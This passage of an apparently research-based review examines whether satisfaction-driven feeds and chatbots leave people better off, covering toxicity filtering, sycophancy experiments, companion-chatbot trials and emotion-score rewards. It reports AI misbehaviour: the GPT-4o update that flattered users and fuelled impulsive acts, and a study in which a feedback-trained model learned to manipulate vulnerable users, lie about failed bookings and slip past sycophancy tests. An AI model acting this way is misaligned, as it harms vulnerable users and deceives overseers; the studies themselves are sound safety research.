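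If this explanation is right, the filter should do the most harm where toxic posts come from people who matter to the user, and the results fit that prediction. Symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained a larger share of posts from ordinary personal accounts. The estimated effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for X, but only 0.01 for Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. The filter affected both Democrats and Republicans but hardly affected independents. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured their own side, 11% favoured the other side, and the rest were unclear, so the filter often hid posts from their allies.

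These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign how many friends people had in their feed or how strong their party loyalties were. Users with many personal contacts on Facebook may differ in other ways that make the filter worse for them. The researchers also considered whether toxic posts let people feel morally superior. The filtered group did rate themselves a little less favourably compared with others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

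The study measured the effect on people who read toxic posts, not on the people those posts attack, and the paper cites evidence that online hatred leads to violence against minorities. Participants used social media mostly on computers, and the study lasted only weeks. The paper concludes that platforms should moderate content differently, not stop moderating it.

#### Comparison with leaving Facebook

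Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether provide a useful benchmark. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite one in which people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections reported wellbeing about 0.09 SD higher than others. In a similar experiment before the 2020 election, deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. A third study used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 to estimate its effect on students' mental health, which worsened by 0.085 SD.

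The findings that people feel better without Facebook and worse without its nastiest posts are compatible. Someone who leaves Facebook also gets back the time they spent on it and no longer compares their life with other people's holiday photographs. These changes could make them feel better overall even if losing the toxic posts did some harm.

The size of the filter's effect is harder to accept. Hiding roughly one item in 13, and only on computers, seems to have done more harm than giving up Facebook did good, although the outcomes are not identical. An effect of 0.05 SD, the lower end of the plausible range, would be less surprising. The analysis includes fewer than half of the people who enrolled, although the filter did not affect who dropped out. The random-hiding group and the similar results in both runs make the finding hard to dismiss, but an effect this surprisingly large needs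 replication by another team.

### Why one experiment found harm and the other did not

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a partial check on the filter experiment, because one of its rankings also targeted toxic posts. People with the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed had almost exactly the same wellbeing as the control group, with a plausible range for the difference of about −0.05 to +0.06 SD. This seems at first to contradict the filter experiment.

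However, the filter removed toxic posts, while the ranking moved them down, so users could still see them by scrolling further or looking for them. The ranking also moved kinder posts up, which might have offset some harm. The surveys also differed. One asked about feeling cheerful and rested and the other about symptoms, and someone can have more anxious days without reporting fewer cheerful ones.

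The amount of toxic material removed may explain most of the difference. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that symptoms rise by 0.19 SD for every ten-percentage-point fall in the toxic share of a feed. If the ranking reduced that share by two points, and the effect is proportional, symptoms would rise by about 0.04 SD, which is too small for the larger experiment to detect. Stray and colleagues have not yet reported how much toxic material people saw under each ranking. Those figures would show whether the two results conflict.

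Neither experiment found that cleaner feeds improved wellbeing, and the plausible ranges for the effect include only small improvements. The results differ on whether cleaner feeds cause harm, which matters more for a platform that hides posts than for one that reorders them.

### Judging a feed by its contents

A designer who can't observe how users feel may measure the feed instead. Software can score every post for toxicity in a fraction of a second without a questionnaire, and it seems obvious that fewer insults will make users happier. The toxicity filter succeeded by that measure, removing more than 99% of the toxic material, so the designer would have had no reason to check whether users felt better.

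A toxicity score is an unusual observer rating because it estimates how strangers would judge a sentence without knowing who wrote it, who is reading it or how the two know each other. It therefore doesn't reliably distinguish an attack from a friend venting. Ratings of good material have similar limits. Add News, which selected outlets that experts consider factual, made people's experience of the platforms worse. Diverse Approval, which relied on a language model's estimate of what people would find valuable, made no clear difference.

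Asking users whether they had noticed anything would not have revealed the problem either. When asked, the filtered group reported no more change in their experience of social media during the study than the control group did. The filtered group had more symptoms and felt lonelier, but apparently did not connect this with their feeds. Questions about satisfaction with each post, like those used to train the two commercial systems, would probably have missed the problem too, because users can't rate posts they never saw.

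The researchers found the harm only because they compared randomly chosen groups on something the filter was not designed to change. A company could run the same kind of comparison before it adopts a new target for its feed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need answers from about 6,300 people in each group, or fewer if it also surveyed them beforehand. Large platforms have enough users for this, but if only 2% responded, as on the platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, the company would have to invite more than 300,000 people per group and would still get answers only from the kind of people who respond to surveys. It would be better to pay a smaller random sample to take part.

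Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could cover toxic posts with a warning and let users decide whether to look, or let them set their own limit. They also propose moderating posts from friends more lightly than posts from public figures. Their experiment tested none of these ideas. A warning would leave the decision to the user, much as a pump lets a surgical patient decide when to take morphine. But the pump limits how often the patient can take a dose. A warning has no such limit, so an impulsive user may tap "view anyway" every time.

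## How people fare after seeking comfort or advice from an AI assistant

Someone who confides in a chatbot can say right away whether it helped, which gives its makers more information than the clicks that social media companies mostly rely on. Researchers have compared these immediate answers with how people behave, how lonely they feel after a month, and whether their depression has lifted after six months.

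### Advice that people like

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person beyond what the facts or their interests support. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user in 39% of cases, while the models did so in about 87% on average. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

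Stanford (2026), Cheng's university, reported that on the first two sets the models endorsed users "49% more often than humans", and the paper uses almost the same words. The figure has to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0%, and a 49% increase on zero is still zero. Readers who take it as a relative increase will conclude that the models endorsed about 58% of the general requests, but they endorsed about 87%. The human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% partly because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned.

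They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed the actions of half the participants, about as often as leading commercial models do, and did not endorse those of the rest. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much an agreeing reply changed their answers.

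| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they felt they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgement were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. People know far more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones, which probably makes it harder for a chatbot to change their minds. The paper describes the one-point rise in the last column as 25%, but that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 6, the rise would be about 33%.

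Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor whether participants thought a human had written it affected how they judged the conflict. Participants often called agreeing replies "objective" or "fair", even though these were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users' impressions are weak evidence that advice is balanced.

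Nobody followed up with the participants to see whether they apologised or whether the friendship survived. In the live chats, the researchers also could not tell who was in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but all three experiments compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones, so the criticism may account for part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that readers often took them as approval.

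*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. In it, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Some of that extra writing may just be people defending themselves, and thinking hard about a relationship doesn't necessarily improve it.

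The unmodified model had about the same effects as the validating one, so most people who take a quarrel to a chatbot are probably getting advice that they like and that makes them think less. Companies train models partly on users' preferences, which helps explain both this advice and the especially flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes other experiments that used a neutral topic for comparison. Some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed or questioned their views, while others talked to one about dogs and cats. The effect in the title suggests that flattery can change users' opinions of themselves as well as their opinions of a dispute.

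### A month of conversations

One conversation is too short to show whether a chatbot makes people less lonely. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

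By the end of the study, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with other people. Everybody used the chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

People who talked to a chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. But they chose how long to talk, so the longer conversations may not have caused these differences. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the month, such as a partner moving out, that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to the chatbot.

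People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text, and ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent. But the researchers adjusted these results for time spent, which the voice had increased. If longer use does harm, the adjusted results leave out some of the harm that the voice caused.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute controlled the chatbot's friendliness more precisely. They trained a set of numbers that can be added to a model's internal calculations to make it joke, claim to have feelings and confide in the user, as if seeking a relationship. Subtracting them makes the model formal and distant. Using different amounts, the team made five versions of one model, from very cold to very warm.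 They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as in Parfit's story of a person who craves a drug that gives no pleasure.

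After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. A company that compared the versions after one conversation would overestimate the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

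People's desire for the chatbot did not fade in the same way. Those with a warm version reported 6 points more sadness, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Over the month, their sadness grew even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Their interest in future AI companionship also rose, by about 6 points compared with people who had a cold version. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and very warm ones put some people off.

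At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe them as twice as likely to do this as people who had talked to it only once, but their figure is an odds ratio, which implies that about 28% of the other group did so. They also classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. That share means little by itself, because random drift in the ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four possible groups. The difference between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

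Dependence is a matter of degree, and feeling somewhat sad at the end of a month-long study is far from true psychological attachment or a behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not find enough evidence to show either.

#### Better moods without better months

People felt slightly better after talking with a warm version of an AI assistant than with a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100. After four weeks, however, the two groups had about the same emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The plausible range for the difference is −0.05 to +0.05 SD, which rules out all but a very small effect. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended the month slightly worse off than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD.

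*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports similar short-term relief in a week-long experiment. Participants felt less lonely after each day's session with a chatbot than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, which the paper attributes to the repeated measurements.

The main comparison in Kirk's trial, between warm and cold chatbots, can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. To test that, the team recruited another 1,506 people who had a single conversation and returned a month later. Trial participants who talked about personal matters every weekday did no better than this group, and those who discussed policy did slightly better. People weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so this evidence is weaker, but it gives no sign that a month of confiding in a general-purpose chatbot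 improved people's emotional health.

### Apps that treat distress

Chatbots designed to treat anxiety and depression have done better. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, on people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half could use it as much as they liked for four weeks, and a control group received nothing. DHInsights reports that users' symptoms of depression fell by 51%, their symptoms of anxiety by 31% and their risk of eating disorders by 19%. All three fell significantly more than in the control group.

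The 51% probably overstates the chatbot's benefit, because some users, like many people with back pain, would have improved without help. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) also reports that users said they could trust the chatbot about as much as a human professional. Users in this trial approved of the chatbot and got better, but that doesn't show that those who trusted it most improved most.

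In a larger trial, researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of a therapy chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, according to ReachMD. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that anxiety fell most in the chatbot group. The group therapy did not reduce anxiety significantly more than the waiting list did, which makes the chatbot's lead over it less impressive.

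The best evidence on lasting benefit comes from a trial in Mexico, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The researchers gave a random half of 1,964 women with mild to severe distress free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. The app is based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and do more of what lifts their mood. In surveys after one, two and six months, the women with access scored 0.29 SD better than those without on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. They also slept better and missed less work, and the share with severe symptoms fell by up to 27%.

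Most of the women had stopped using the app long before the last survey. The share using it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% at two months and under 10% at six months. The researchers also extended access from three to six months for some of the women, again chosen at random. This increased use by 39% but brought no further benefit. A company that judged the app by usage would have concluded that it was failing and tried to bring back women who no longer needed it.

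The women appear to have learned practices they could use on their own. Those with access to the app went on doing more of what it recommended, such as breathing exercises, regular sleep routines and setting boundaries with other people. Better sleep and healthier habits may account for up to half of the improvement. Women with access were also 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, so the app did not replace human care.

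The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the diary and the exercises. The women knew whether they had been given the app, and some may have reported feeling better out of gratitude. Gratitude seems less likely to explain a difference that lasted after most of them had stopped using the app.

#### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

Differences in the participants and comparisons might explain why the therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots had different results, though the amount of conversation doesn't obviously do so. The results therefore don't establish that the therapy apps worked because their makers aimed at lasting recovery, while general-purpose chatbots are designed for pleasant conversation.

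| | Participants | Compared with | Time spent per person | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | General adults | Other versions of ChatGPT | About 2.5 hours | Very small differences |
| Kirk and colleagues | General adults | Colder versions of the same model | About 1.7 to 3.3 hours | No difference in emotional health |
| Heinz and colleagues | Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders | No treatment | About 6 hours | Symptoms fell more than in the control group |
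| Angelucci and colleagues | Women in distress | No app | About 4 hours | 0.29 SD better |

People in distress have more room to improve than the general public, and doing better than nothing is easier than doing better than another chatbot. So an ordinary friendly chatbot might also have helped the Mexican women, and Mindsurf might have done little for Kirk's participants.

The aim probably matters, because practising a sleep routine could plausibly help someone feel better in six months, while hearing that they were right about their sister is unlikely to. But none of these trials tested this directly. A direct test would randomly assign distressed people to either a therapy app or a friendly general-purpose chatbot, then compare the two groups' ratings after each conversation and their symptoms months later.

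### Unhappy people who confide the most

Trials last weeks or months and mostly give people a chatbot they did not choose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied people who already used Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. An early version of their paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated chats containing more than 413,000 messages.

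Just under 12% of survey respondents said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, but PhillyVoice reports that about half described one as a friend, companion or romantic partner. The question about their main reason allowed only one answer, as shown in the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Someone who came mainly for entertainment could therefore be attached to a character without being counted in the 12%.

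Users who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with chatbots tended to report lower wellbeing. Stanford (2026) notes that confiding in another person is usually associated with higher wellbeing. Intense chatbot use was also associated with lower wellbeing among people with few friends or relatives to turn to, especially if they used chatbots for companionship. Other intense users were doing well, including those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful.

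One possible explanation is that confiding in a chatbot does harm, perhaps because it can't truly confide in return or because it replaces a friend who could. But unhappy people also have more to confide. Someone who has lost her job may tell a chatbot everything because she feels terrible, and a survey the next day would record high disclosure and low wellbeing even if the conversation had helped her.

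The randomised trials partly test whether talking about personal matters causes harm, since they assigned people to personal topics regardless of how they felt. Kirk's participants ended up 0.06 SD worse off than those who discussed policy, and Fang's were very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects. If talking about personal matters is harmful, the harm is small at the amount tested, so much of the pattern on Character.AI probably comes from unhappy people disclosing more. However, talking for ten minutes a day on a set topic may be very different from spending hours telling secrets to a character one loves.

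The pattern is useful to a company even if confiding does no harm. A user who suddenly discloses a great deal may be having a hard time, which is a reason to ask how they are and who else they can talk to, but not to stop them from talking.

### When satisfaction predicts later benefit

The experiments show whether a change that pleases users also leaves them better off, which is probably more useful for a designer to know. None of these reports shows that the people most satisfied after a conversation did best later.

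Immediate feedback is most informative when the goal is also immediate. If the man whose engagement has ended only needs to calm down enough to sleep, how he feels at the end of the conversation is close to what matters, and his thanks are reasonable evidence of it. They are much weaker evidence of whether he will be coping in a month. Kirk's participants felt a little better after each day's conversation with a warm chatbot, but the conversations made no difference to their emotional health.

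People who are satisfied with a conversation can also benefit later if it gives them something they can use, as the therapy apps seem to have done. Satisfaction is likely to be a misleading sign of benefit when people are pleased because the chatbot agreed with them. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister may give a chatbot the top rating for taking her side, but that rating leaves out the view of her sister, who is also harmed.

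Later use is also hard to interpret. Most of the Mexican women left the app and were still better off, while people who talked to a warm chatbot wanted more of it even though it had not improved their emotional health. The number of visits doesn't show whether a user who stopped coming back recovered or gave up. Finding out requires asking about the problem that brought the user there, such as whether she has spoken to her sister or how she has been sleeping.

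## Training assistants on users' ratings and simulated emotions

Training a chatbot to earn users' approval is risky because people can like a reply and be no better off a month later. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update trained this way to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

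OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI believes the thumbs data contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering reply scores higher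 once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

This is the company's early assessment of its own product, and it includes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The episode is more informative about testing. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably shared the bias of the reward it was meant to check. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

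OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good. In a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by language models. After each round of conversations, they updated the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then had it talk to more simulated users.

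| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user's good first experience of it | To leave out the dangers |
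| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model behaved well in most of these settings at first, but began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short planning horizon did not prevent manipulation.

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged a relapse, so the researchers also tried making only a few users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful replies. If 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, a model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 980 of them, but a model that can identify the other 20 and encourage their harmful behavior can please all 1,000. The model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were gameable. It encouraged harm when a user's background suggested dependence or gullibility, even if the background never explicitly described the user as gullible, and gave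 everyone else appropriate advice.

#### Fixes that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy-like chats, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

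Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. They showed none when only 2% of users were gameable, because a test that averages over ordinary prompts will miss behaviour that the model shows only to so few users. The safety examples made the tests more misleading by improving the scores without reducing the harm in the therapy-like chats. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because when the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

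All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because the harmful choice always led to a good experience there. The study therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many users do. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human annotators' approval learned to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. A model usually knows nothing about paid annotators, which makes them harder to target individually than chatbot users, who tell it a great deal about themselves.

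### A language model that plays the unhappy person

A simulated user can report feelings as well as approval. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built a system called SAGE at the Chinese technology company Tencent to test how well chatbots give emotional support. A language model, usually DeepSeek-V3, plays someone who wants to talk, and the test goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a character with a personality, a recent problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. It also writes down which kinds of reply will make the character feel better or worse.
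2. The chatbot replies to the character's message.
3. The simulator considers what the chatbot meant, whether the reply fits the hidden intention and how the character would feel about it. It then changes the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10.
4. It writes the character's next message in a tone that suits the new score, without revealing the hidden intention.
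5. If the score reaches 100, which counts as success, or falls below 10, which counts as failure, the character says goodbye and the conversation stops. Many conversations end with a score in between and count as neither.

Suppose a woman whose colleague took credit for her work starts with a score of 50 and wants someone to listen. Asking whether she has told her manager might lower the score by 6 points, while acknowledging how much the work meant to her might raise it by 8. The chatbot would need at least five good replies to reach 100.

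In 11 of the 100 test scenes, the character feels blameless and wants the chatbot to agree. A chatbot scores well in those scenes by taking the character's side. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the same behavior made people less willing to repair a relationship. In other scenes, a chatbot scores well by responding differently, such as by giving a balanced analysis or helping the character self-reflect.

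A version of GPT-4o from March 2025, a month before the withdrawn update, ranked first among 18 models. Its average final score was 79.9, and it succeeded in 51 scenes and failed in four. But the scores depend heavily on which model plays the person. Across ten chatbots, the average was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o, which scored stock reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" more highly. The chatbots' ranking changed much less, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between simulators. A score of 100 means something different with each simulator, a weakness that a fixed pain threshold shares, so SAGE is better at comparing chatbots than at deciding when someone has had enough help.

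### Turning the emotion score into a reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by many of the same researchers, used SAGE to train a chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The reward was the final emotion score divided by 100, so a conversation that ended at 79 earned 0.79. Conversations ended when the character's emotional goal was met or after ten turns.

| | Before training | After training |
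|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Successes | 2% | 42% |
| Failures | 76% | 9% |
| Average score in everyday small talk | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Score on a mathematics test | 77.8 | 76.6 |

These results are for the best version, which wrote private notes before each reply. A version trained the same way without notes reached 61.7. The small model almost matched the March version of GPT-4o at emotional support but scored well below it in small talk (62.1 against 80.9).

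#### Whether the reward is verifiable

Wang and colleagues describe the emotion score as a "verifiable" reward. The term comes from fields such as mathematics, where a program can check a model's answer against the correct one, but there is no correct answer for how an invented character feels. The researchers argue that the score is consistent because the simulator derives it through set steps from the character's personality, goals and conversation. At best, that makes the score reliable, which doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a patient who gives a rating of 4 every time is also reliable. The hidden intention is written down in advance, so someone could check whether a reply fits it, but the simulator still determines how many points the reply is worth.

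The evidence that the emotion score is valid comes from tests in the SAGE paper. Emotion scores had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper understands and accepts a client. DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a client, by rating the private thoughts it had written while playing the character. It also rated the quality of the conversations, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the emotion scores. Both correlations therefore mostly measure how consistent DeepSeek-V3's outputs are with each other.

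In a smaller check, four annotators read 100 excerpts and said whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. SAGE matched the majority in 90% of cases, a good result given that the annotators agreed with one another only 78.5% of the time. But they judged only the direction of the change, not its size or whether the user needed more help. They were also judging, as observers, what a person should feel. By comparing nurses' and doctors' estimates with patients' own scores, researchers found that the staff underestimate pain. No such comparison was possible here because the users were simulated.

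Another weakness of the training results is that DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. When Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on a stricter version of the simulator, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained on the stricter version did worse on both tests, scoring 66.4 on the ordinary one and 44.7 on the strict one, perhaps because a weak chatbot rarely pleased the stricter simulated users and so had few successes to learn from.

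Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned real empathy, based partly on evidence that its higher scores did not come simply from writing longer replies. But a model can exploit a score in other ways. Praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice stayed rare. This pattern may reflect what distressed people want, or only what DeepSeek-V3 rewards.

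### A realistic point of success

In SAGE, a conversation counts as a success only if the character reaches the top of the scale. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nanjing University and Alibaba, sets a separate success point for each scene, because some people can't reasonably leave happy. For example, a customer who doesn't get a refund may at best leave less angry. The simulator tracks the user's distress and the state of the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to trust and engage with the chatbot. Both measures have a starting value, a success value and a failure value.

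If the final value x is on the success side of the start, the score is

(x − start)/(success − start).

If it is on the failure side, the score is

−(x − start)/(failure − start).

Suppose a user's distress starts at 80, with success at 30 and failure at 97. If it ends at 45, the score is (45 − 80)/(30 − 80) = 0.7. If it ends at 90, the score is −(90 − 80)/(97 − 80), or about −0.59. Scores can't go above 1, so the chatbot gains nothing by reducing distress from 30 to 0. The cap builds an acceptable level of distress into the reward and gives the chatbot less reason to keep helping someone who has had enough. In this example, each point of added distress also lowers the score almost three times as much as a point of relief raises it.

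The final score is the average of the distress and relationship scores. If the relationship moved halfway to its success value, it would score 0.5, and the first conversation would score 0.6 overall, or 60 on the benchmark's scale from −100 to 100.

A language model proposed the success and failure values, and a second model checked them. People wrote or collected the original situations for the test scenes, and the researchers reviewed each finished scene. The success values are therefore informed guesses about what people in these situations would accept.

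The benchmark has four kinds of scene. The table shows the best result among 15 models when Qwen3-Max played the user, and the results for Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the 15, before and after Zhu and colleagues trained it.

| Scene | The chatbot's task | Best of 15 | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Comfort someone after a bad event | 56.5 | −43.3 | 43.5 |
| Charm | Start a conversation and build rapport | 43.8 | 14.6 | 37.8 |
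| Repair | Regain trust after its own mistake | 19.3 | −35.9 | 15.6 |
| Defense | Stay firm but warm under pressure | −2.4 | −21.4 | 0.2 |

All 15 models scored below zero in the Defense scenes, which means they left the simulated user worse off than at the start. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues sampled, some models refused rigidly and offered little comfort, while others wrote long, polite replies that did not address the user's concern.

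They describe this as a weakness in holding boundaries, but the formula measures how the user feels, not whether the chatbot held the boundary. A chatbot that rightly refuses to help a man track his former fiancée may leave him angrier and get a negative score. If it gave in, it might get a positive score, depending on how the simulator reacted. A company that trained on this score would need a separate check that the chatbot had refused when it should.

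The human check was better than SAGE's. People talked to two unnamed models in the same scene and chose the one that handled it better, producing more than 4,000 judgements. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from simulated users played by Qwen3-Max, and at 0.70 with the ranking from those played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures exclude each simulator's rating of its own model, because both self-ratings were biased. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user itself but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. People also ranked two Gemini models higher than the simulators did, apparently because these models used phrases like "let's figure this out together". But the participants were acting out set scenes, so even this check doesn't show how well the models comfort people in real distress.

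#### Crediting individual replies

A final score doesn't show which replies helped, so Zhu and colleagues also trained on the changes in the simulator's score after each reply. They subtracted the conversation's average change from each one, so changes of 6, 0 and −3 became 5, −1 and −4. The adjusted values add up to zero, so they shift credit between replies without changing the conversation's total. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average rose from −22.4 to 22.4, compared with −4.9 when the final score was the only reward.

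Some of the improvement was specific to the simulator used in training. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user, the trained model scored 16.6. On SAGE, which has different scenes and another simulator, training raised its score by about 12 points, from 16.3 to 28.7. The model in *RLVER* gained 66 points on SAGE after training on SAGE itself. The two studies used different models and methods, but the contrast suggests that much of a large gain can come from learning what scores well with one simulator.

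*MICA* (2026) also rewards each reply, according to how much closer it brings a simulated user to having their needs fully met. If the reward instead depended on how close the user already was, a clumsy reply to someone nearly satisfied could get a higher reward than an excellent reply to someone in despair. However, its target is complete satisfaction, without the realistic limit that EIBench sets.

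### Rising scores and worse replies

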